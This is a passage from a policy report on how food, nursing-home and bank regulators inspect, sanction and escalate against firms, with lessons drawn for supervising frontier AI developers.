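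### Plans and practice in food safety

American law requires the food facilities that the FDA oversees to be inspected at least once every three years if they are high-risk and at least once every five years if they are not. At the current number of facilities in each tier, that means about 5,300 inspections of high-risk facilities a year and 11,200 of the others.

In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that the FDA had not met its food inspection targets since the 2018 fiscal year. The pandemic had interrupted inspections, and the agency had trouble recruiting and keeping investigators. Sorting facilities into tiers has little effect if there are too few inspectors to treat the tiers differently. A law setting up AI supervision would therefore need to provide for staff as well as inspection intervals.

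Inspecting often is not enough either. The Department of Agriculture oversees meat plants, and inspectors usually visit them every day, far more often than the FDA's inspectors visit other food facilities. In 2024 listeria bacteria killed ten people and put dozens more in hospital, and investigators traced the outbreak to liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. Inspectors had recorded 69 breaches of the rules there in the previous year, including mould, insects and meat residue on equipment.

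More visits would probably not have helped at Jarratt, because inspectors already knew that the plant was dirty. It kept operating until the outbreak, and the company closed it that September. How long a problem lasts after an inspector first records it is a better measure of a regulator than the number of inspections, which would have made the plant look well supervised.

### Continuous supervision of the largest banks

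For many years, American supervisors examined each bank about once a year and judged its loans and other assets as they stood on that date. Hirtle and colleagues write that in the early 1990s, when new financial products were spreading quickly, supervisors began to look at how a bank managed its risks, so they could judge how it would cope with new risks.

For the largest banks, supervision is now continuous. In 2014 the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Their work has several layers:

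- Banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business and risks. Reading these takes up most of the team's time.
- Supervisors regularly meet people at the bank, from board members to specialists, and ask open questions, such as how a manager became comfortable with a decision.
- At longer intervals, the team examines one subject in depth. It may also look at the underlying data if the bank's own summary seems incomplete or misleading.

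The team mostly assesses whether the bank's risk management is sound and leaves the bank responsible for managing the risks. It can do this without being based in the bank's offices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, tends to station staff permanently in banks' offices, but British supervisors generally do not.

Supervisors dedicated to one bank get to know its systems and managers, and emergencies elsewhere are less likely to draw them away. Where banks share supervisors, each bank gets less attention when others in the same district need more. An AI regulator with a single pool of experts would have the same problem if an accident at one developer occupied all of them for months.

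Long contact with one firm can also make supervisors too sympathetic to it. And supervisors who study banks one at a time can miss dangers that arise from the connections between them, as happened before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Supervisors now do more horizontal reviews, in which they examine the same issue at several banks at once. These reviews would also be useful for overseeing AI developers, because officials could compare how each company tested for the same dangerous ability.

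Even under continuous supervision, a firm still knows more about its business than its supervisors do. A large bank produces far more material than a team of 20 can read, so the team depends on the bank to select and summarise it. Rules that restrict business discussions to company email and phones help supervisors check them later, but employees can still talk privately in person.

### What supervisors of AI would see

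Peter Wills, who wrote GovAI's case for supervision, would start with regular reports from each developer on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more information about any system that worried them, read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and observe meetings. They would learn about new abilities before the public did, and about models that a company used only internally.

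Wills expects that supervisors will at first mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to others. If supervisors found a serious risk, they could delay a release or require changes to a model and, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that officials should have such wide discretion only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim is important enough to outweigh the risks of that discretion.

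A more intensive version of the proposal copies the dedicated bank teams. Supervisors would be entitled to any evidence that the developer's own safety staff relied on, or should have relied on. The table compares the layers of bank supervision with what AI supervisors might do under the two proposals.

| | Largest banks | Frontier AI developers, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent reports** | Daily to quarterly figures on business and risk | Regular reports on safety and testing, and automatic data from the company's own monitoring systems |
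| **Regular contact** | Meetings with everyone from board members to specialists | Interviews, and attendance at internal meetings |
| **Records on request** | Internal documents and communications | Written reasoning that models produce before they answer, and logs of their output with users' identities removed |
| **Deep reviews** | Close examination of one subject or set of data | Repeating a surprising safety test, testing a version of the model without its usual refusals, or examining the model's internal workings |

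Supervisors might also need to see training data if they suspected that someone had tampered with it. They would seldom need the company's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets. If a regulator assigned 15 to 20 people to each company, as the Fed does, it would need 90 to 120 staff for six developers. That is a small number for a government, but it might be hard to hire that many people with the right skills when AI companies pay much more.

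METR has already tried something similar by agreement with Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not public, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on what was missing. A supervisor with legal powers could see such evidence without the company's consent and act on it without publishing it. Outsiders would then have to trust the supervisor's judgement, as readers of the assessment have to trust METR's.

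### The security risk of access

A supervisor's files would hold secrets like the ones Anthropic redacted, but from several companies. This would make the supervisor an attractive target for hackers, as Wills acknowledges. The worst loss would be a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Supervisors could reduce the risk by examining a model's internal workings at the developer's offices, without taking a copy of the weights. But this gives the developer more control over the examination. If supervisors use its computers, the developer may be able to see what they are looking for, and they have to trust that the model they are given is the one the developer uses. Supervisors could bring their own testing software and check the results against the developer's records.

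Even with these precautions, supervisors' notes and reports would still contain sensitive information. Supervisors could avoid keeping details they did not need, but they would have to keep enough to justify a decision if a developer challenged it in court.

### How fast models change between visits

If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported, they will grow between two examinations t months apart by a factor of

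2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Time between examinations | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| **1 month** | 1.2 times |
| **3 months** | 1.8 times |
| **6 months** | 3.2 times |
| **1 year** | 10 times |
| **3 years** | About 1,000 times |

A year of growth at this rate would take the best public models from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Officials who examined a developer once a year would find models capable of a very different kind of work at each visit. The three-year row, which matches the inspection interval for high-risk food plants, is too far ahead to be a serious forecast, but it shows how badly that interval would suit AI.

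The rate of growth seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time within 10 per cent of 3.6 months, horizons would grow between about eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A regulator would therefore be safer basing its inspection intervals on the trend than on one model's exact score.

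A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all of similar difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so the finding gives little reason to discount the growth in today's much longer horizons.

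A stronger objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses METR's chart to estimate the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, then compares the estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend in METR's chart.

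If Naam is right, models would change less in practice over a year between examinations than the table suggests. But a supervisor has to worry about the most a model can do as well as what it usually does. A model that fails at most messy office projects might still be able to break into a computer system, because that task has a clear goal and the model can attempt it many times.

Examining a developer only when it releases a model would not solve the timing problem either, because the company may already have used the model internally for months. Supervisors could instead combine frequent reports with deep reviews that they can start at any time, for instance when a model still in training does unexpectedly well on a test.

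Deep reviews also take time. During a two-month review, horizons would grow by nearly half, and the company might replace the model before the findings were ready. Supervisors can partly avoid this problem by examining how a developer tests and guards its models, as bank supervisors examine risk management, because procedures usually change more slowly than models. They would still need to test the newest models themselves, because even a well-run developer can miss a danger that its procedures were not designed to find.

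## What sanctions the ladder needs, and which ones work

Once inspectors find a problem, the regulator has to get the firm to fix it. The table lists American regulators' main tools for this, from mildest to harshest. Each column is ranked separately, so two sanctions in the same row may not be equally severe.

| | Food | Nursing homes | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mildest** | A list of the inspector's observations | A plan of correction that the home writes | A supervisory finding |
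| | A warning letter | A plan or staff training that officials dictate, or a state monitor | A written agreement |
| | An import alert, or seizure of products | A fine, per day or per breach | A cease-and-desist order |
| | An injunction or consent decree | Denial of payment, often only for new residents | A fine |
| | A mandatory recall | A temporary manager | Removal of managers |
| **Harshest** | Suspension of registration | Termination from public funding | Closure |

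An import alert lets officials hold a foreign firm's goods at the border. A consent decree is a court order that a firm has agreed to. A supervisory finding is a formal notice that a bank must fix a named weakness, with no legal penalty attached. Few nursing homes could survive without public funding, which comes from Medicare and Medicaid. These programs are the main payers for three-quarters of residents, according to *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025).

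Regulators can skip rungs. The federal rules for nursing homes, in eCFR's *Enforcement of Compliance for Long-Term Care Facilities with Deficiencies* (1994), base the sanction on how serious and widespread the problem is. An isolated failing that has harmed nobody may lead to compulsory training. If a breach has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death, officials must install a temporary manager or end the home's funding, and the funding stops within 23 days unless the home removes the danger. This is close to Macrory's idea that the seriousness of an offence should help set the starting level.

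### The missing middle in food safety

When FDA inspectors find serious violations at a food facility, the agency usually asks the firm to correct them. *Challenges Remain in FDA's Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2017), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, examined what the FDA did after 1,535 such inspections between 2011 and 2015. The FDA sent a letter or held a meeting in 73 per cent of cases and did nothing in 22 per cent. It went to court in 4 per cent and used its own enforcement powers, such as detaining food, in 1 per cent. Over the five years it suspended two registrations, and it ordered no recalls in response to these inspections.

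Most enforcement should happen at the bottom of the pyramid, so the rarity of court cases is not in itself a failure. The FDA reinspected 766 of the facilities it had written to or met with, and about four in five had no further serious violations. Some might have improved anyway, but the figure is consistent with persuasion often working.

The other fifth are the problem, and about three-quarters of them had repeated exactly the same violations. At one plant, rain leaked through the roof above a food preparation area, and inspectors found listeria. The FDA sent a warning letter soon afterwards. Three more inspections over the next two years found the plant still dirty and contaminated.

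The FDA had poor options once a letter had failed. Court action took 6.7 months on average to begin. Suspending a registration stops a facility from distributing any food, and the law allows it only above a set level of risk. The agency had no general power to fine a food facility without going to court. In 2010 the inspector general recommended that the FDA consider asking Congress for that power, and the page for HHS OIG's *FDA Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

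Without sanctions in the middle of the ladder, officials who face a plant that is bad but not yet disastrous must choose between another letter and something close to closure. A power to fine would probably help, since Shimshack and Ward found that a single extra fine for water pollution deterred other firms too. It might also be quicker, since the actions that the FDA could take without a court began after 2.8 months on average, although these may have been the most urgent cases.

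The FDA was often slow to send even warning letters. It aims to send them within four months of an inspection, but nearly half took longer and a fifth took more than six months. A food plant can usually keep selling its products in the meantime.

HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) found that the agency did not carry out a follow-up inspection within six months for 91 per cent of serious violations between 2017 and 2023. The pandemic accounts for some of the delay, but without a return visit the agency had no basis for moving to a tougher sanction.

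Over the same period, the number of facilities with serious violations fell from 222 a year to 56, while the number the FDA inspected fell by only 19 per cent. Food plants may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have become less willing to record a violation as serious. The inspector general told the FDA to find out which explanation was right.

### When fines become a cost of business

Fines give nursing home oversight the middle rung that food safety lacks. *Just a Slap on the Wrist* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, imposed 8,402 fines in 2023, which made up 74 per cent of its sanctions. Fines that built up daily averaged about $30,700, and one-off fines about $10,200.

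Schumacher compared the fines with the patient revenue of 3,745 homes that received them. For more than half, the year's fines came to less than 0.25 per cent of that revenue. At that rate, a home with patient revenue of $10 million would have paid less than $25,000. If it was fined for employing too few nurses, and one more nurse would cost $80,000 a year, the home would save money by paying the fine every year instead of hiring.

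Many homes do not pay even that. Schumacher cites earlier research which found that most serious violations never led to a fine, and that a home's chance of being fined often depended more on which state it was in than on the care it gave. In 2023 Illinois and New York each had about 4.5 per cent of the country's nursing homes, but Illinois homes were fined almost $30 million and New York homes $3.4 million.

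Raising the fines also carries a risk, because many homes make almost no profit. Schumacher (2026), in *The effect of civil money penalties on the financial performance*, studied more than 12,000 homes between 2012 and 2019, when the average profit margin was 0.2 per cent. Fines worth less than a day's operating expenses were associated with a profit margin 0.86 percentage points lower, and fines worth three days or more with a margin 3.56 points lower.

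The fines alone cannot explain these differences, since a day's expenses are only 0.27 per cent of a year's. The homes may also have paid for repairs, lost residents or already been in trouble. Still, a home that makes no profit may cover a fine by spending less on care.

One medical society has proposed that CMS reinvest each fine in the nursing home that paid it. Critics reply that homes would then treat violations as unimportant. A regulator could address both sides' concerns by requiring the firm to spend a set sum on fixing the problem, on top of what it would have spent anyway, though officials would have to check that the spending was extra.

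There is little good evidence on whether the fines deter violations. The worst homes receive the most fines, so a simple comparison would make fines look harmful. Chen and Dillender provide better evidence on citations, the formal records of violations that can lead to fines. They followed homes before and after 14 types of citation and compared them with homes that had not received the same type.

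The effect of a citation depended heavily on which rule a nursing home had broken. A citation for not having a registered nurse on duty for at least eight hours a day cut later violations of that rule by more than 40 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two years. A citation for not having "enough" nurses had no detectable effect on nurses' hours.

Chen and Dillender found that the citations that worked tended to have precise criteria or to concern more serious or widespread problems, which carry larger fines. They could not observe the fine for each citation, so the evidence on precision and the size of fines is suggestive. It implies that a sanction for inadequate safety testing would work better if the law specified which tests an AI developer had to run and when to report them. However, a developer might then run only those tests.

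### Homes that improve and relapse

CMS supervises nursing homes most closely through its Special Focus Facility programme, which has room for 88 of the country's worst homes. Inspectors visit these homes every six months, about twice as often as others. A home graduates once inspectors find no serious violations in two regular inspections in a row, or in any inspections prompted by complaints during that time.

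Most of the improvement does not last. HHS OIG's *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025) tracked 495 homes that graduated between 2013 and 2022, and 318 of them (64 per cent) had another serious violation within three years. Seventeen declined so badly that officials put them back in the programme, one of them twice. Judging the programme by these figures also requires knowing how often ordinary homes have a serious violation within three years.

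The test for graduating may be part of the problem. Chen and Dillender found that nursing homes across the country add staff during inspections and return to usual levels the next day. A home can therefore pass two inspections without changing how it runs in between. One state agency told the inspector general that some homes focus on getting off the list quickly.

CMS also relied on one rung of the ladder, the fine. It fined 86 per cent of homes while they were in the programme, and the median fine was $9,750. Of the homes that received any sanction in the programme, 37 per cent got a correction plan that officials dictated and 15 per cent got compulsory training. One home received 11 fines and no other sanction in more than three years. CMS's policy called for a tougher response each time a home had serious violations at consecutive inspections, but CMS did not follow it in a quarter of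 these cases.

The HHS inspector general recommended that CMS make more use of sanctions that change how a home works. State officials spoke well of one such sanction, the dictated correction plan. One plan, which the state considered a success, required a home to find the root cause of a dangerous failing, check its policies against industry standards and hire an outside consultant. CMS rejected the recommendation, and the inspector general's office closed it as unimplemented in June 2026.

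CMS had some reason for doubt, since the case for these plans rested largely on interviews. Homes that kept their improvements had also received far more fines than correction plans. Staffing more clearly distinguished these homes from those that relapsed. Three years after graduating, the homes that kept their improvements averaged 3.87 hours of nursing care per resident per day, compared with 3.56 in the others. The additional nurses may have prevented violations, or better managers may have both hired more nurses and prevented violations in other ways.

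Sanctions on a single home can also miss the people who decide how many nurses it employs. Seven owners had at least 10 per cent of their homes in the programme at some point between 2015 and 2022, but CMS does not consider ownership when it selects homes. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it fined a small subsidiary for a decision its parent company made.

### Top rungs that hurt the wrong people

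CMS can end a home's public funding, but it seldom does. Of the 562 homes that left the Special Focus programme between 2013 and 2022, 71 (13 per cent) had closed or lost their funding. One home stayed in the programme for more than five years and had 195 violations before CMS acted.

CMS explained that closing a home may send its residents far from their families. Residents with dementia need a new home with a free bed in a suitable unit and enough staff to look after them. But some state agencies argued that closure gets residents away from bad care. Both can be right, depending on whether there is a better home nearby.

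Other sanctions put pressure on the owner without moving residents. CMS can refuse to pay for new residents while still paying for current ones. A temporary manager can hire and dismiss staff, spend the home's money and change its procedures. Yet CMS used temporary managers at only three homes in the programme in ten years. It blamed its budget and a shortage of qualified candidates, which suggests that a regulator should find qualified managers before it needs them.

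Banks are easier to close because deposit insurance protects most customers, though the insurance fund then bears much of the cost. The Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* (2024) put the fund's expected loss from the March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank at about $22.5 billion.

A regulator of frontier AI would have to protect hospitals and other customers that relied on a developer's models. It could bar the developer from taking new customers or releasing a more capable model, while leaving existing services running. It could put an outside manager in charge of security or safety testing. If the danger came from a model already in use, only withdrawing it would help. The regulator could make the threat of withdrawal more believable by requiring important customers to have a tested plan for switching to another supplier.

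### Publicity as a sanction

A regulator can also punish a firm by publishing what inspectors found and letting customers react. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards showing each restaurant's hygiene grade. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California, and their study became a standard example of the benefits of disclosure.

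Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) overturned this finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards with or without the cards. When the researchers applied the same test to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

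They also tried better methods, but these could not have detected even a large benefit because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. The reanalysis removes the evidence that grading reduced illness, but does not show that grading failed to reduce it.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. The neighbouring counties are the fairer comparison because they had been through the same outbreak, although grading might have improved their restaurants too.

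The effect of publicity on customers is easier to measure. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, though this does not show that fewer diners fell ill.

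Grades can lose their meaning if inspectors become generous. Transparency Policy, a website on disclosure rules, describes earlier research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

Publicity would probably be a weaker sanction against AI developers than against restaurants. Diners have a reason to heed a bad hygiene grade because they may get food poisoning if they ignore it. A company that buys access to a model with poor safeguards against weapons misuse bears very little of the risk. It may care more about price and performance, and a public warning that a model was unusually good at hacking might even attract some buyers.

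### Strong powers that bank supervisors left unused

Bank regulators have a sanction for almost every situation, including several of moderate severity. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, took 16 formal and 11 informal enforcement actions over consumer protection in 2025. The FDIC ordered about $150 million in fines and $1.2 billion in repayments to customers, so making a firm repair the damage can cost it far more than the fine.

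The FDIC issued 15 orders in November 2025 and February 2026, according to Orrick's *FDIC publishes November 2025 enforcement actions* (2026) and the FDIC (2026). Two were consent orders, which are cease-and-desist orders that the bank accepts. Three banned individuals from banking, and most of the rest lifted earlier orders. A ban can remove a dishonest employee without harming depositors, but it does little about a bank whose whole board manages it badly.

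Many banks may fix their problems after a supervisory finding, but supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were reluctant to go further even when problems persisted. GAO found that supervisors had identified numerous concerns at both banks as early as 2018 but never issued an enforcement action that would have forced the banks to act. The Federal Reserve began preparing one against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished when the bank failed seven months later (Reg Report, *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities*, 2023).

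This reluctance dates back to at least 1991, when GAO's *Bank Supervision* found that all three federal bank regulators preferred to work informally. The report examined 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the shortage.

Supervisors may also hesitate because they have no clear rule to enforce. In November 2024, GAO noted that the Federal Reserve had no regulation or enforceable guidelines on corporate governance and risk management under the main banking statute. GAO thought this might have delayed stronger action against Silicon Valley Bank.

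The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) have since narrowed their own discretion. Under a rule they have applied since 2 November 2026, an "unsafe or unsound practice" must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that the practice must also have already done material harm or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to put the insurance fund at material risk. The rule also sets standards for supervisory findings, and the OCC (2026) says that it puts material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documents.

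This should spare banks some trivial findings, but weak processes are often the first sign of trouble. An AI supervisor under a similar rule might have to overlook careless safety testing until it could show that serious harm was likely.

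## When to escalate: judgment or automatic triggers

Supervisors may wait even when they know about a problem and have the power to act. A law can let them decide when to escalate, or it can set an escalation trigger, a fact or measurement that obliges them to move a firm to a higher rung. Supervisors with discretion can respond to dangers that lawmakers did not foresee, but they can also put off unpleasant decisions. A fixed trigger makes delay harder, but it helps only if the measurement gives a warning in time.

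### Prompt corrective action

During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let many failing savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover. This is an example of forbearance, when a regulator chooses to delay or avoid acting on a known problem. Forbearance is risky because the owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose, so they may gamble with government-insured deposits. In 1991 Congress required regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls, a system called prompt corrective action.

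Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it shows how much the bank can lose before it cannot repay everyone. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, while Tier 2 includes some long-term debt and reserves for bad loans. The system uses three main ratios:

- Total capital ratio = (Tier 1 + Tier 2) ÷ risk-weighted assets
- Tier 1 ratio = Tier 1 ÷ risk-weighted assets
- Leverage ratio = Tier 1 ÷ average total assets

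The table lists the thresholds as of 2011. Regulators later raised the thresholds for the Tier 1 ratio and added a common equity ratio.

| Category | Total | Tier 1 | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well capitalised** | At least 10% | At least 6% | At least 5% | No special restrictions |
| **Adequately capitalised** | At least 8% | At least 4% | At least 4% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
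| **Undercapitalised** | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Must carry out a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth |
| **Significantly undercapitalised** | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulator must add harsher measures, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
| **Critically undercapitalised** | – | – | – | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

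A bank must pass all three tests to belong in either of the top two categories. A bank becomes critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity, a strict measure of shareholders' money, falls to 2 per cent of total assets or less. Its main regulator can then keep it open beyond 90 days only if the deposit insurer, the FDIC, agrees and both document why this would cost the insurance fund less in the long run. Officials can also treat a bank more harshly than its ratios require if it is in an unsafe condition.

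Suppose a bank has $1 billion in total assets, $700 million in risk-weighted assets, $60 million in Tier 1 capital and $14 million in Tier 2, and its property loans go bad. For simplicity, assume its assets stay the same size and its tangible equity equals its Tier 1 capital.

| Losses so far | Tier 1 capital | Total ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $60 million | 10.6% | 8.6% | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
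| **$15 million** | $45 million | 8.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | Adequately capitalised |
| **$25 million** | $35 million | 7.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% | Undercapitalised |
| **$35 million** | $25 million | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.5% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| **$42 million** | $18 million | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised |

When the 90 days begin, the bank still has $18 million of shareholders' money on paper. Closing it at that point should leave enough to repay depositors. But if its remaining loans are worth $50 million less than its accounts show, the $18 million will not cover the difference, and the insurance fund may have to pay.

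### A trigger that went off late

The financial crisis was the system's first big test, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) concluded that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and 30 had recovered. All 270 failures cost the fund money, and the losses, as a share of the banks' assets, were similar to those at the 25 banks that failed without first entering these categories.

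That comparison does not prove the system was useless, since some of the 25 failed because they suddenly ran short of cash. Nobody knows how much larger the losses would have been if regulators had been free to wait. Regulators told GAO that the rules encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late sign of trouble, because loans go bad and earnings fall before a bank records enough losses to reduce its capital much. Nearly half the banks that failed after entering the three lowest capital categories had been there for two quarters or less. Measures of loan quality and liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash) were important predictors of failure. A review by several inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) also found that regulators had applied the rules properly but that relying on capital limited what the rules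 could do.

Regulators did not use their discretion to make up for the late trigger. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year before they failed. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or its capital fell below the threshold. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. An earlier trigger would give them more time to act, but it would also catch more banks that would have recovered anyway.

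### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its tier

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. As money poured into the industry, the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

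The Fed supervises banks in tiers based mainly on size. In 2018 it raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which kept Silicon Valley Bank in the lower tier for at least three more years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even though the bank was growing fast.

The bank crossed the threshold in February 2021, and the Federal Reserve expanded its team from about 8 people to 20. Staff described a "cliff effect" because supervision changed abruptly and nobody had planned the handover. According to the Fed, supervisors had not prepared earlier partly because senior officials worried that they would apply large-bank standards too soon. The stricter rules also took effect slowly, with the bank's first Fed stress test not due until 2024.

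The new team soon found serious problems, as this timeline from the Fed's April 2023 review shows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **July 2021** | The old team's last rating of the holding company is "satisfactory" |
| **November 2021** | The new team issues six findings on liquidity. It considers a downgrade but postpones it |
| **May 2022** | Three urgent findings criticise the board, risk management and internal audit |
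| **From July 2022** | The bank repeatedly fails its own liquidity stress test |
| **August 2022** | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and plan an informal agreement requiring it to fix its problems |
| **November 2022** | Supervisors issue a finding on the bank's interest-rate models |
| **10 March 2023** | The bank fails with the agreement still in draft |

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. Supervisors had spent more than seven months on the draft agreement, which several offices had to approve. They also considered waiting for the results of further examinations.

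Most of the delays seemed reasonable at the time. The new team hesitated to overturn a rating that was only months old. The bank was profitable, and its managers were responding to criticism. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement on the bank's computer systems because they did not expect policymakers to support it.

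The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* suggests that in May 2022 supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action that limited the bank's risk-taking or required it to hire an outside reviewer while it fixed its problems. They could also have treated the failed liquidity tests as a breach of the rules. Instead, they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational".

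On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion on 9 March and another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

### Capital ratios that raised no alarm

The bank tripped none of the capital triggers. At the end of 2022 its common equity ratio, a stricter version of the Tier 1 ratio, was 12.1 per cent, far above the minimum. The bank had been allowed to calculate its capital without deducting unrealised losses on bonds it might sell. The Federal Reserve calculated that including those losses would have lowered the ratio only to 10.4 per cent.

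The bank had much larger losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) put these losses at more than $15 billion, compared with tangible common equity of $11.8 billion. Such bonds normally repay their full value, so the losses would matter mainly if the bank had to sell early, which a run could force it to do. An internal Fed report in June 2022 had already listed the bank among those with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

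A liquidity trigger would have gone off much sooner. Rules that applied before 2019 would have required the bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. The Fed estimates that the bank would have fallen short in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Under the weaker version due to apply to it later in 2023, it would have passed every month. Whether a trigger goes off therefore depends on the threshold lawmakers set as well as on what they measure.

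The bank might have managed its cash differently if the stricter rule had applied, but the trigger would have been more valuable as a warning than as protection. Even full compliance would not have covered the run. The estimated shortfall in February was about $14 billion, and customers tried to withdraw about ten times that in two days.

One failure is not enough to tell how often supervisors wait too long, but earlier reviews had found the same problem. The Federal Reserve cites a 2011 study of 35 failed banks, which found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time.

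In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), critics argued instead that supervisors had concentrated on compliance processes, governance and immaterial risks rather than the financial dangers that destroyed the bank. The list of 31 open findings gives this some support, since only one was directly about interest-rate risk, while about a dozen concerned computer systems and data security. In 2020 and 2021, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but had only given advice.

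But some of the earliest warnings were findings on process. Supervisors criticised the bank's liquidity planning 16 months before the run and its board about nine months before. They failed to connect those weaknesses to the bank's bond losses, and then failed to escalate.

### What bank supervisors changed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 GAO urged the Fed and the FDIC to fix weaknesses in how they escalate concerns. The reforms that followed dealt more with which concerns deserve attention. In new operating principles, the Federal Reserve (2025) told supervisors to focus on material financial risks and take timely, proportionate action. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, denied that this narrowed their work.

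According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), the principles restrict when supervisors can issue findings and bring back milder "observations" for lesser problems. Under the principles, supervisors also should not give a bank's management disproportionate weight in its overall rating. In April 2026 the Fed replaced them with a longer version, which Guynn and Williams (2026) describe in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. The new version adds the aim of identifying significant threats as early as possible, according to Orrick's *Fed issues updated statement outlining supervisory principles* (2026).

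The Fed did not join the August 2026 rule in which the FDIC and the OCC narrowed the definition of an unsafe practice. It has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

The new approach might have pushed examiners to look at Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses sooner, but it would also have made the August 2022 downgrade harder to justify. Supervisors lowered the bank's overall rating even though management was the only one of its six component ratings below satisfactory. The reforms would help most if supervisors could recognise a material risk early, which they did not do at this bank.

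### Looking for an equivalent of capital in AI

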